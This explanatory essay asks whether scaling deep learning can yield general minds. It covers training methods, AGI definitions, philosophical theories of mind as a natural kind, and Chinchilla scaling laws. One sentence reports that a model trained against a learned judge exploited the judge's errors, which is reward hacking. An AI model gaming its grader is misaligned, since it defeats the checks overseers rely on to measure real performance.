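# Could scaling up deep learning produce general minds and a theory of them?

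## What is being asked, and what are the methods?

Deep learning is a way of building computer systems by training them. Engineers feed data to a large network of simple numerical units, and an automatic procedure gradually adjusts the network to improve its outputs. Developers have found that networks become more capable with scaling, which means increasing their size, their training data and the computation used to train them while keeping the same basic method. This process produced the language models behind today's AI assistants.

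Scaling up deep learning raises three questions. Could the process produce a general mind, able to learn and act well across many kinds of task? Would the mathematics of the process, once worked out, explain what minds are and how they behave? And how could anyone tell whether a trained network belongs with people and animals in a natural category of minds, a group whose members share properties for a common reason?

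People often answer these questions together, but answering one does not settle the others. Evolution made minds without any theory of them, and the essay *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* takes this as proof that making a general intelligence is somehow feasible. Engineers likewise ran steam engines before they had a science of heat, and *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) compares current AI development to that period. A theory can also come first. Alan Turing described a universal computing machine in 1936, before anyone had built one, and a researcher might similarly work out a sound theory of minds before anyone has built a mind.

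Recognising a mind is a different skill from building one or explaining it. Biologists credit paper wasps with memory for one another's faces, though nobody can build a wasp or derive its behaviour from equations. *Mathematics of Intelligences*, a white paper by Abbas, Alharthi and colleagues from a 2024 research programme at UCLA, uses this example among many. It finds that the fields studying animals, people and machines still lack a common framework for explaining what they observe.

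### Networks, parameters and loss

A network is a long formula that turns input numbers (for a language model, a coded stretch of text) into output numbers. Each layer multiplies and adds the numbers it receives, then applies a simple nonlinear function to the results. The multipliers are the network's parameters, which Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* calls "numerical knobs". Training changes the parameters but not the formula's structure. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), from a research group at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents six models ranging from 1.1 billion to 379 billion parameters. *Kimi K3* (2026), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reports a model with 2.8 trillion.

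The loss is a single number that measures how badly the network does on some data. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) lowers it in many small steps. For example, suppose a model predicts y by multiplying x by a single parameter w. The data follow the rule y = 3x, but training starts at w = 1 and uses only example pairs of x and y.

The procedure draws an example at random, say x = 2 and y = 6. The model predicts 2, which is too low by 4, and squaring the error gives a loss of 16. Calculus supplies the slope of the loss with respect to w:

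2 × (wx − y) × x = 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16

A negative slope means raising w will lower the loss. The procedure therefore subtracts from w the slope times a small number, the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.05, w moves from 1 to 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. The model now predicts 3.6 on the same example, and the loss has dropped to 5.76.

A second example, x = 1 and y = 3, has a slope of −2.4 and moves w to 1.92. Suppose somebody recorded the third example wrongly, as x = 1 and y = 1. Its slope is +1.84, and w falls back to about 1.83. The method is called "stochastic" because each step depends on random samples. A single step can move w away from 3, but many steps together move it towards 3.

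In a real network, the procedure computes a slope for every parameter at once, averaged over a large batch of examples. The largest K2-Horizon model went through 450,000 pretraining steps, each on about 33.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words), for a total of 15.1 trillion tokens. Its developers used AdamW, a variant of SGD that sets the size of each parameter's step based on its recent slopes. No one specifies what any parameter should represent. Researchers use singular learning theory, a mathematical account of models in which many parameter settings give the same behaviour, to try to explain which settings training tends to produce.

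### How developers train current models

Training a language model begins with pretraining, in which the network predicts the next token of a text. It assigns a probability to every possible token, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that follows. If the text is "The capital of France is Paris" and the network gave "Paris" a probability of 0.25, the loss on that token is 1.39. A probability of 0.5 would lower it to 0.69. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to past training runs, that predict how the average loss falls as models and data grow.

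The K2 Team pretrained a model on web pages, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages. About 10 trillion tokens were synthetic, meaning that software had generated or rewritten them. Describing pretraining as imitation of what people wrote is therefore no longer accurate, although the synthetic text derives from human text.

Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards works differently. The model attempts tasks whose results a program can mark, such as a sum with a known answer or code that must pass tests, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives the procedure in full. For each question the model wrote 16 answers. A rule-based checker scored each one, and the procedure then compared every score r with the group:

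advantage = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and we ignore a small reward for correct formatting, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the right answers and lowers it for those in the wrong ones, within limits that keep the model from changing too much at once. If only one answer were right, its advantage would be +3.87, so a right answer affects the update more when right answers are rare. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

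DeepSeek applied this to a pretrained model without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when the researchers took a vote over 16 answers. The answers also grew longer, as the model began to write hundreds or thousands of tokens in which it checked steps and tried alternatives, though the reward depended only on the final result and its format. DeepSeek attributes the added length to the model's own adaptation, but this is only partly right, because accuracy and length both jumped at step 8,200, when the developers doubled the maximum length of an answer.

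Besides building bigger models, developers can now use more computation by letting a model reason longer before it answers. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* reports that open models had mostly relied on longer reasoning, with sizes staying near a trillion parameters, until Kimi K3 increased both model size and reasoning length.

Current systems combine these methods. After pretraining, the K2 Team trained its largest model on a further 1.9 trillion tokens of selected material, including records of software agents at work. It then made five copies and trained each by reinforcement learning in one domain, such as search or scientific reasoning. Each copy acted in an environment, for instance a search engine or a simulated user, and a verifier scored the outcome. The team then merged the five sets of parameters into one model and trained the merged model on demonstrations to fill the remaining gaps.

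"Scaling" therefore no longer means text prediction alone, which changes what anyone arguing about its limits has to show. In Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with the AI researcher Abram Demski, Demski describes each new training method as having a higher ceiling. Pretraining alone can at best reach the level of work that people produce in quantity. Training on human ratings can reach the level at which people can tell better answers from worse. Checkable rewards can go beyond both, because the marking doesn't depend on human judgement.

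That last step is limited because many worthwhile tasks have no answer that a program can check, which *SARL* (2026) calls a bottleneck of verifiability. When DeepSeek trained for general helpfulness, it had to use a second network as the judge. It used that judge only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps because longer training led the model to exploit the judge's errors. Much of the dispute about scaling depends on how far skill learned on checkable tasks carries over to the others, which is an empirical question.

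### Generality, mind, agency and consciousness

Generality is the ability to learn and act well across many kinds of task, including kinds not met in training. It differs from level of skill. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser illustrates the difference with a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. Generality also comes in degrees. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares a scheme that sorts systems into narrow and general with a later one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel that has five grades. Only a system that can do every intellectual task people can do gets the highest grade.

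A mind is a system with the organised capacities that humans and many animals share, such as learning, modelling the world, pursuing ends and reasoning. Organisation matters here because two systems can do the same tasks and be put together differently. People who lose language through brain damage can often still do mathematics or play chess, but Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google whom Musser interviewed, sees no such clean separation between language and reasoning in language models. So evidence that a network is general is not yet evidence that it is a mind. A network could also be a mind of a limited sort without being very general, just as a crow has a mind but nothing like human breadth.

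Agency is the pursuit of goals through action. A chess engine has a little agency, but only within one game. A freshly pretrained language model is closer to the opposite, since it covers many subjects but has no steady goal. Later training in simulated environments is largely an attempt to make it pursue goals over many steps.

Consciousness concerns whether there is anything it is like to be the system. Agüera y Arcas complains that many people who ask about general intelligence are really asking about consciousness. None of the three questions depends on it. Researchers can study whether a network learns, plans and reasons as animals do, and whether a theory explains that, without settling whether the network feels anything.

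### The shifting meaning of "AGI"

At first, "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, was a term used by a small group of researchers who wanted to build thinking machines. One of them, Ben Goertzel, told Musser that people at the time took you for a "nutcase" if you said you wanted to do this. Companies have since adopted the term, and as used in 2026 it has little fixed meaning.

In March Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said on a podcast that AGI had been achieved. The host's proposed standard was an AI that could run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. Huang had in mind something like a short-lived hit app, and Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang claims AGI has arrived, though experts remain divided* (2026) reports that he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. In September OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, and the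 company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought AGI was here. Huang again said that it had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test.

Definitions of AGI use different criteria. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's definition, based on "economically valuable work", with Google DeepMind's, based on "most cognitive tasks". Gizmodo mentions leaked documents in which OpenAI defined AGI as a system able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI series of reasoning tests, asks for a machine that learns new things roughly as efficiently as a person, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wants human-like reliability, according to Il Giornale's *Tutti aspettano l’AGI, ma nessuno sa davvero cos’è*.

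Astra's results support opposite verdicts under these standards. ARC-AGI-3 places a system in unfamiliar environments without instructions, so it must work out the goal itself. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard set-up and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. On 96% of levels, it needed fewer actions than the median person. These results count in Astra's favor under Chollet's definition, although ARC Prize, which runs the test, cautions that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. On AutomationBench, a test of automating work tasks, Astra scored 41.4%, which is weak support for the claim that it outperforms people at most paid work. Agüera y Arcas dates AGI to the first models that mastered language, several years before Astra.

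More test results will not resolve this kind of disagreement. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) traces much of the confusion to people using different definitions without saying so. Defining AGI as "human-level" does not solve the problem. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that people differ widely in ability, schooling and access to tools, and that there is no agreed set of tasks on which to compare them with a machine. A claim that AGI has or has not arrived therefore has little meaning unless the speaker names a standard.

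### The main positions

The disagreement over whether deep learning can produce general intelligence is clearer than its vocabulary suggests if we separate doubts about language models from doubts about deep learning. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, denies that scaling language models alone will reach human-level AI. But his alternative, as Transformer describes it, is also a trained network that predicts compressed descriptions of what it observes instead of raw words or pixels.

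Some think scaling is enough. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that he still holds his 2017 "Big Blob of Compute" hypothesis, which says that a few inputs, such as computation, data and length of training, matter most. Others, including the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, expect deep learning to suffice with new training methods. Sutskever says in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that present models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Benson-Tilsen thinks a strong mind requires something beyond present deep learning, because it rests on many algorithmic ideas that evolution found through a very long and rich search, most of which people do not have. Some consider the question badly posed, because generality has no sharp boundary and, as *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman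 Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues, human ability is too specialised to be the measure of it.

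## Is "mind" a natural category?

Gold is a natural category. A chemist who measures the melting point of one pure sample can expect the same result from every other, including gold not yet mined, because every gold atom has 79 protons and the metal's behaviour depends on that. Things weighing over a kilo also form a category with a sharp boundary, but it supports almost no predictions. It includes both a cat and a large bag of flour, and studying one teaches us nothing about the other.

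Species are harder to define than gold. A tiger can be born white or lose a leg, and no visible feature belongs to all tigers and to nothing else. Species also have no sharp boundary where one is evolving into another. But tigers resemble one another because they inherit similar genes and breed together, so a vet who has treated ten of them knows a good deal about the eleventh. Philosophers call categories like gold and tigers natural kinds because findings about the members we have studied carry over to the rest. A category can have that feature without a sharp boundary, so minds may still be more than an arbitrary grouping even if generality has no clear boundary.

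### Clusters held together by a mechanism

The philosopher Richard Boyd's account of kinds suits cases like the tiger. In what he calls a "homeostatic property cluster", many properties regularly occur together because some mechanism produces them. *A Property Cluster Theory of Cognition* (Buckner, 2015) defines a kind as the largest class of items in which a significant number of scientifically interesting properties cluster because of at least one shared causal mechanism. The contents of Buckner's car trunk don't meet this definition, and neither do things about the size of a toaster. A member can lack some of the properties, but having only one or two is not enough for membership. Researchers should also expect to discover more properties that members share.

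Buckner proposes that cognition is a broad category like metal, whose members include memory for events, mental maps and reasoning about order. Iron and lithium differ in many ways, but both conduct heat and electricity because the outer electrons of metal atoms can move freely through the solid. Chemists grouped the metals together long before they knew this. The mechanism also makes sense of odd cases, such as mercury, which is liquid at room temperature.

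Cognition is somewhat narrower than mind, which also includes the pursuit of goals, but it is the part scientists know best how to test. Buckner takes his list of properties from comparative psychologists, who study animals and need to distinguish cognition from reflex and simple conditioning.

| Property | A test for it |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity to context | Vervet monkeys that hear a recorded eagle alarm run out of a treetop, but hunker down if they are in a bush |
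| Speed on new problems | Monkeys that face a long series of two-choice puzzles learn the later ones faster |
| Forming classes | Pigeons that have practised on many triangles respond to new ones, and their response drops sharply for other shapes |
| Abstract relations | The chimpanzee Sarah judged whether two pairs of objects had the same relation |
| Combining senses | Horses look longer when one horse walks out of sight and a different horse's call comes from that direction |
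| Inhibition | An animal drops a learned response after the experimenter reverses which choice earns a reward |
| Ordering | An animal that has learned only neighbouring pairs in a series chooses correctly between items further apart |
| Expectation | Rooks look longer at pictures of a container floating above a platform |

The ordering test shows how researchers try to exclude simpler explanations in such experiments. An animal learns from separate pairs that A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats E. The experimenter then offers B and D together for the first time. Each was the rewarded choice in one training pair and the unrewarded choice in another, so simple conditioning should not make the animal prefer either. An animal that reliably picks B has apparently combined the pairs into a series.

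It is less certain that the eight properties cluster, because most research groups specialise in one or two kinds of test. Buckner relies on a review by Lefebvre and Sol, who report that tool use, innovation, imitation, speed of learning and success at reversal learning correlate across many bird and mammal species. If these abilities competed for the brain's resources, a gain in one would often mean a loss in another, but researchers rarely find this.

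The mechanism is harder to identify. One candidate is the medial temporal lobes, which contain the hippocampus, since damage there impairs many of the eight abilities. But the size of the hippocampus predicts only 11.5% of the variation in cognitive ability. Another candidate is a style of wiring that many brain networks share, and models of it use quantities that vary continuously. Buckner later made gradual variation into a general objection in *Transitional Gradation in the Mind* (2016). He argues that when a series of slightly modified forms connects two candidate kinds, any choice of how similar the members must be is arbitrary.

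Whether an artificial system belongs in the category depends on how finely one describes the mechanism. Only animals qualify if the mechanism has to be hippocampal tissue, but almost every trained network qualifies if it can be any process that learns relations among stimuli. Buckner suggests that mathematical and neural-network models of the hippocampal region may have the right level of detail. If he is right, his theory does not exclude artificial networks in principle.

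### Roles, patterns and maps

Functionalists define mental states by what they do, regardless of the mechanism. Pain, for instance, is the state that injury causes and that causes wincing and a wish for the pain to stop. Ned Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism*, contrasts this with behaviourism, which defines mental states by sensory inputs and dispositions to act. Functionalists also include a state's relations to other mental states, so they can deny a mind to something that behaves exactly as if it had one.

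Block has doubts about functionalism, but his *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) gives a good reason to find it attractive. Suppose we meet Martians, trade with them and enjoy their films, and then discover that they process information quite differently from us. Denying that they are intelligent would be chauvinism. But a functional category supports fewer predictions. A pendulum clock and a quartz watch both keep time, but someone who can repair one may not be able to repair the other. If minds share only their functional roles, what we know about how human memory fails may not apply to Martians.

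Block mainly argues that the right behaviour is not enough for intelligence. He imagines programmers who list every conversation that a person could type in an hour, keep those in which one party always replies sensibly, and store them in a machine. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After each further reply from the judge, it does the same with the conversations that match everything said so far. The machine would pass an hour-long Turing test, in which a judge questions a machine and a person by text and tries to tell them apart. Yet Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance.

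Nobody could build this table. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation uses about 100 of them, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that a definition of intelligence fails if a counterexample is even logically possible. A critic could add to the definition a requirement to avoid such explosions, which the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held to be the task of intelligence. Block replies that this concedes his point, because the requirement concerns what happens inside the machine. In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Hanoch Ben-Yami rejects Block's inference, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour itself shows that it lacks intelligence. Block concludes only that at least one kind of inner process rules intelligence out, and he admits that he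 can't say much about what the right kinds have in common.

Daniel Dennett's criterion for a mind is whether treating something as one makes it easier to predict. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) starts with a picture made of 900 black and white dots, which takes 900 bits to describe dot by dot. If the dots form regular black bars except for nine that are out of place, a short rule and a list of the nine exceptions can describe it. Ten bits can specify any position among 900, so the list takes about 90 bits. If a random half of the dots were wrong, this kind of description would be no shorter than the dot-by-dot one. Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot version, whether or not anyone has found it.

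Dennett then applies this to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to one simple rule about their neighbours. In principle, one could build a computer out of these cells and have it play chess. One could predict its next move by applying the rule to trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps, but it is far quicker, at some risk of error, to ask what a good player would do. Dennett calls this the intentional stance, which means predicting a system by attributing beliefs and goals to it. We take the same shortcut when we expect someone to duck a thrown brick.

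Two people can therefore find different patterns in the same data and both be right. In Dennett's example, one bettor uses a simple pattern with many errors, another uses a complicated one with few, and both get rich. This makes having a mind partly a matter of degree. It also doesn't explain why the shortcut should work on the next system we meet. Dennett's partial answer is that selection favours good design, so systems that design themselves tend to settle on sensible rules without having them written down anywhere. If he is right, predictions based on good design should carry over between species, though predictions based on anatomy may not.

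In *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds* (1984), the computer scientist Aaron Sloman proposed listing what different systems can and cannot do, and then explaining what gives them those abilities, instead of looking for a single dividing line. He expected many breaks between thermostats, amoebae, apes and computers, and wrote that the space of possible systems "is not a continuum, nor is it a dichotomy" (quoted in Ball's *The Book of Minds*, 2022). AISB (2026), a British society for AI research, makes a similar case in a talk synopsis, warning that a narrow view of minds encourages people both to humanise AI and to think of human thought as mechanical.

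Sloman's proposal is compatible with Boyd's account, since a map of minds might show dense clusters with empty space between them. But Ball judges that the mapping has barely begun, and until researchers find such clusters, we can infer little else about a system from its place on the map.

### Is general intelligence all or nothing?

Thane Ruthenis thinks that there is one important line, and that it separates general intelligence from everything else. In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, an online essay, Ruthenis argues that a system either has this property or lacks it, and that systems with it work in a qualitatively different way. The discussion under the essay spells out the argument:

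1. A general mind must be able to construct a description of any new environment, including an abstract one such as an unfamiliar field of mathematics. This requires Turing-completeness, the ability to carry out any computation given enough memory and time, which a system either has or lacks.
2. It must also have a planning procedure that can take any such description and work out what to do.
3. That procedure depends on Turing-completeness, so general intelligence is all or nothing too.

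Ruthenis illustrates the planning procedure with noughts and crosses. Someone who had forgotten the game, heard the rules again and had an hour to think would see that the centre square is a good choice before playing any practice games. An animal that finds a new fruit, by contrast, has to taste it, and learns at the same time what the fruit is and whether to eat it. Ruthenis also argues that people seem able to understand why any animal acts as it does, which would be surprising if human minds were just another set of specialised skills.

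Commenters on the essay were unconvinced. One pointed out that Turing-completeness is an extremely low bar, since even some computers with a single instruction meet it. Another said that engineers have combined general-purpose computers with planning programs for decades without any sudden jump in ability. This commenter thought that people and other animals probably learn in similar ways, and that language and culture let people accumulate far more knowledge. A third saw differences in resources, which vary by degree, and in knowledge, which grows in lumps but shows no single jump. When this reader treated general intelligence as all or nothing, they switched between doubting that humans have it and believing that most animals do. Ruthenis replied that only a creature with the special planning procedure could have language and culture at all.

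The commenters have the stronger case. A car either has an engine or doesn't, but cars with engines still differ in speed. Similarly, a planner that accepts any description might make poor plans from most of them. Ruthenis also holds that a weak general intelligence would look the same from the outside as a very capable system without general intelligence. The line might still exist, but we could find it only by examining how a system works inside.

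Kaarel Hänni argues in *general intelligence is not that definite* (2025) that there is no principled threshold for general intelligence. He thinks of intelligence as a collection of structures for thinking, such as words, mathematical concepts and research methods. Humanity keeps adding to the collection and is nowhere near finished. We could set the threshold at a certain number of structures, or a certain rate of growth, but he sees no good reason to pick one number over another.

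Hänni argues against drawing the line at the ability to acquire new structures, because that ability is also a growing collection and is much the same thing as ordinary thought. For example, a mathematician who studies a failed proof to repair it is thinking about both mathematics and how to do mathematics. Hänni separately argues that no one could ever completely understand thinking. He does accept one natural threshold, the point at which an artificial system becomes smarter than humanity, but he considers it natural because of how much it matters to us.

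Hänni admits in a footnote that there seems to be "a unity to being good at things", and that this is hard to explain if intelligence is made of so many different structures. He leaves the problem unsolved. Buckner's theory would predict this unity, because abilities that share a mechanism should tend to rise and fall together. It can also accept most of what Hänni says about thresholds, because a category can be informative despite borderline cases. Chemists learn a great deal from knowing that something is a metal, even though some substances fall between metals and non-metals.

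### Five test cases

The octopus brain evolved separately from ours, but octopuses show several of Buckner's eight properties. These depend on the brain's vertical lobe, whose wiring researchers have compared with that of the hippocampal region. Buckner suggests that octopuses may be a borderline case, as mercury is among metals. If they belong in the category, an octopus that is good at reversals should also be good at combining sight and touch, and damage to the lobe should harm both abilities. A functionalist would say the octopus has a mind if its states interact as hunger, belief and fear do. We could then predict how hunger affects its choices, but nothing about its brain. Dennett would ask whether we can predict its behavior well by supposing that it wants the crab in the jar. Ruthenis, who denies that animals have general intelligence, would predict that an octopus can't work out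 how to use something new without trying it. Sloman would first record what it can do. Hänni's scale lets us guess only roughly how hard a problem it can solve.

The intentional stance works very well for a chess engine, but only within the game. We can predict that the engine will capture an undefended queen without knowing anything about its code. Buckner would still exclude it from the category of minds because it lacks most of the other properties in the cluster. A functionalist might find states that act like beliefs about the board, with no connection to beliefs about anything else. Sloman would call it a system with one highly developed ability, Ruthenis would say it lacks general intelligence, and Hänni would say it has a few excellent structures for thinking. None of these views gives us any reason to expect that the engine could learn noughts and crosses.

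Analysts often predict correctly that a company will cut its prices because it wants to keep its customers, so on Dennett's view the pattern is real. A functionalist could also accept a company as a mind if its files work as memories and its plans as intentions. On Buckner's view, the problem is that a company is flexible mainly because its employees are. Block describes a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so the skill in his play is theirs. A company does more than that, since it organises work that no employee could do alone, but its mechanism still differs from that of a single brain. Findings about individual minds therefore may not apply to companies. For example, after learning an ordered series, people and crows compare A with E faster than B with D, but there is no reason to expect the same of a company. Ruthenis's planning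 procedure would be in the staff, so the company should lose its generality if they left. Hänni, who treats humanity as a whole as something that thinks, could place a company on his scale and expect it to improve as it adopts better methods. Sloman would compare the company's abilities with those of its members before deciding what to call it.

Block's lookup table could pass a typed version of nearly every test on Buckner's list. It also seems to pass Dennett's, because Block suggests that the programmers might base the replies on an imaginary Aunt Bertha, and asking what she would say is much easier than searching 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. Buckner and the functionalists would reject the table because its entries are separate. If someone edited one reply so that Aunt Bertha was born in Leeds, every other conversation would stay the same, whereas a person who learned this about herself would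 change many of her answers. A table made for an hour's conversation also has no replies after the hour ends. Ruthenis and Hänni could exclude the table because it neither plans nor finds new ways to think. Sloman could place it at an extreme, with enormous storage and almost no processing.

A language model can't be Block's table, because even Kimi K3 has far too few parameters to store 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. It has to produce its replies from something much more compact. This rules out only the extreme case, though. Block also describes a hybrid that combines some stored conversations with a set of tricks, and he thinks it might do as well as most people in a Turing test.

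On Dennett's approach, a model has a mind to the degree that we can predict it by treating it as something with knowledge and goals. Functionalists need to know whether its internal states affect one another as beliefs and desires do, which conversation alone can't establish. Sloman would expect it to occupy a new region in the space of possible minds, with its own mixture of strengths and gaps. Hänni would ask which structures for thinking it has, without expecting a definite point at which it becomes a mind. Ruthenis wrote that the language models of the time only appeared to communicate, and did so by reflex. If that were still true, models should do badly in games they have never seen. GPT-6 Astra's scores in the unfamiliar environments of ARC-AGI-3 count against this, although the test lets models experiment, so it doesn't isolate the ability to plan from a description alone.

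Buckner's theory would be most informative if a language model met its conditions. Passing typed versions of his eight tests would be weak evidence, because the training data may well include accounts of the original experiments. Researchers would need to show that one mechanism produces several of the abilities, and it would help to find similar internal structure in systems that learned in different ways. They could then use findings about animals to predict how models behave. For example, when a model has just learned a new ordering, items far apart in it should be easier to compare than items close together, and disabling the mechanism behind this should also make the model worse at handling abstract relations. Without a common mechanism, success on one kind of task would be weak evidence of success on another, and developers would have to test each ability separately.

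## How strong is the case that scaling leads to general intelligence?

The case for scaling begins with a regularity: as developers increase parameters and data, the loss falls along a smooth curve. The best-known formula for that curve comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 language models, the largest with about 16 billion parameters, and fitted this scaling law to the final losses:

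L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, since nobody can be sure of the next word in a novel. The term with N is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and the term with D is the extra loss from limited training. The fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

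For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives

1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94

With ten times as many parameters and ten times as many tokens, it gives

1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 = 1.81

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the second model needs a hundred times as much computation as the first. The probability assigned to the actual next token, geometrically averaged over the text, rises from about 14% to 16%. An ideal predictor would reach 18%. The hundredfold increase in computation therefore halves the avoidable part of the loss, and halving it again would take roughly another hundredfold increase.

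Hoffmann and colleagues built Chinchilla to test their advice on dividing computation between model size and training data. Training it took about as much computation as training Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters, but Chinchilla was a quarter of the size and was trained on more than four times as much data. It outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tasks. Developers have since used far more training data, and the K2 Team used more than ten times as many tokens as Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla.

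Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues later revised the constants in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They recovered 240 of the original results from a published chart by reading the loss off the colour of each point. Their fit gave E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding β had made the published formula even less accurate. With the new constants, the two predictions become 1.97 and 1.89. The old prediction for the larger model, 1.81, is slightly below the new estimate of the floor, E, which is uncertain by about 0.03.

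The practical advice still held after the correction. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best ratio of tokens to parameters, about 20 to 1, hardly changes with scale because α and β are nearly equal. Predicting the loss itself is harder. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula does poorly when it is fitted to small runs and used on large ones, and that it does worse as the gap in computation widens.

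It is less clear why loss should follow a power law at all. Standard results for simple networks and for SGD suggest exponents of about 0.5, well above the fitted ones. Eric Michaud and colleagues propose that a network learns many separate patterns, the most common first. Each new pattern is rarer than the last, so learning it lowers the loss by less. If the patterns' frequencies fall as a suitable power of their rank, the avoidable loss falls as a power of the number of patterns learned. With an exponent of 0.34, a network that learns ten times as many patterns still has 46% of its earlier avoidable loss. The 2026 work on noisy quadratic systems instead treats training as noisy steps down a bowl-shaped surface. Both approaches can explain why total loss falls smoothly, but we can't tell from either which patterns a general mind needs.

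### From lower loss to general intelligence

The argument from scaling laws to general intelligence has four premises:

1. Loss keeps falling as developers scale up.
2. A network can reach a lower loss only by capturing more of the structure behind the data.
3. Enough of that structure amounts to general intelligence.
4. The necessary parameters, data and computation are attainable.

Loss has kept falling across the range that researchers have studied, so the main doubt about the first premise is how far the trend continues beyond that range. Hoffmann and colleagues found that their smallest models gave different projections from their larger ones. Their recommendations also differed from those of Kaplan and colleagues, who in 2020 had suggested using a tenfold increase in computation to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times the data, partly because they had used the same learning-rate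 schedule for every run. A scaling law therefore depends on the training method as well as the quantity of resources.

Arithmetic shows why a network might have to learn the structure behind its training text to reach a lower loss. Suppose the text contains many sums like "347 + 286 =". There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, and a network could in principle store every answer. A procedure for addition needs far less storage and works for sums that never appeared in training.

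But a network can also lower its loss by memorising names, stock phrases and whole passages. Chinchilla's loss per byte was 16% lower than Gopher's on old books from Project Gutenberg, but less than 3% lower on a set of mathematics problems. Jurassic-1, another model of the time, did worse than Chinchilla on nearly every kind of text but better on the mathematics. A lower average loss is good evidence that a network has learned more, but we can't tell from the average what it has learned.

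The premise that enough structure amounts to general intelligence is most convincing for an ideal predictor, which, as Hoffmann and colleagues define it, may use any function, however much computation it takes. For example, a web page might list large numbers followed by their prime factors. The author could easily make the list by multiplying primes together, but a predictor that sees the large number first has to factor it. Predicting text perfectly can therefore require more ability than writing it. But no real network matches the ideal predictor, and nobody knows how close one must get to count as generally intelligent.

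A smooth fall in loss also doesn't translate into a smooth gain in useful abilities, because learning an important ability may barely change the average loss. Suppose some rule of reasoning matters for one token in 10,000, and learning it raises the probability the model assigns to those tokens from 10% to nearly 100%. The average loss falls by only 0.0002, compared with 0.12 for the hundredfold increase in computation above.

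On long tasks, by contrast, small improvements in per-step accuracy compound. If a task has 100 steps and any error ruins it, a model that gets each step right 97% of the time succeeds on about 5% of attempts. At 99% per step it succeeds on 37%, and at 99.9% on 90%. These figures are only illustrative, because real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, but they show how someone could predict the next model's loss quite accurately and still be surprised by what it can do.

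The case for scaling text prediction alone is weakest on data, which may run short before computation does. Hoffmann and colleagues' projections pair a model of 10 trillion parameters with 292 trillion training tokens. That is about 19 times what K2-Horizon's largest model used, and much of that model's training text was already synthetic. Training on the same text many times isn't a simple solution, because Hoffmann and colleagues expect their results to hold across datasets only if the data isn't repeated. Developers can make more synthetic text or turn to reinforcement learning, but then they can no longer use the 2022 formula to predict the results.

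### What models could do by late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), its researchers timed human experts on a range of mostly software tasks. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long the experts take, at which it succeeds on half its attempts. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. That is the time experts would take, and o3 would fail about half its attempts at tasks of that length. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

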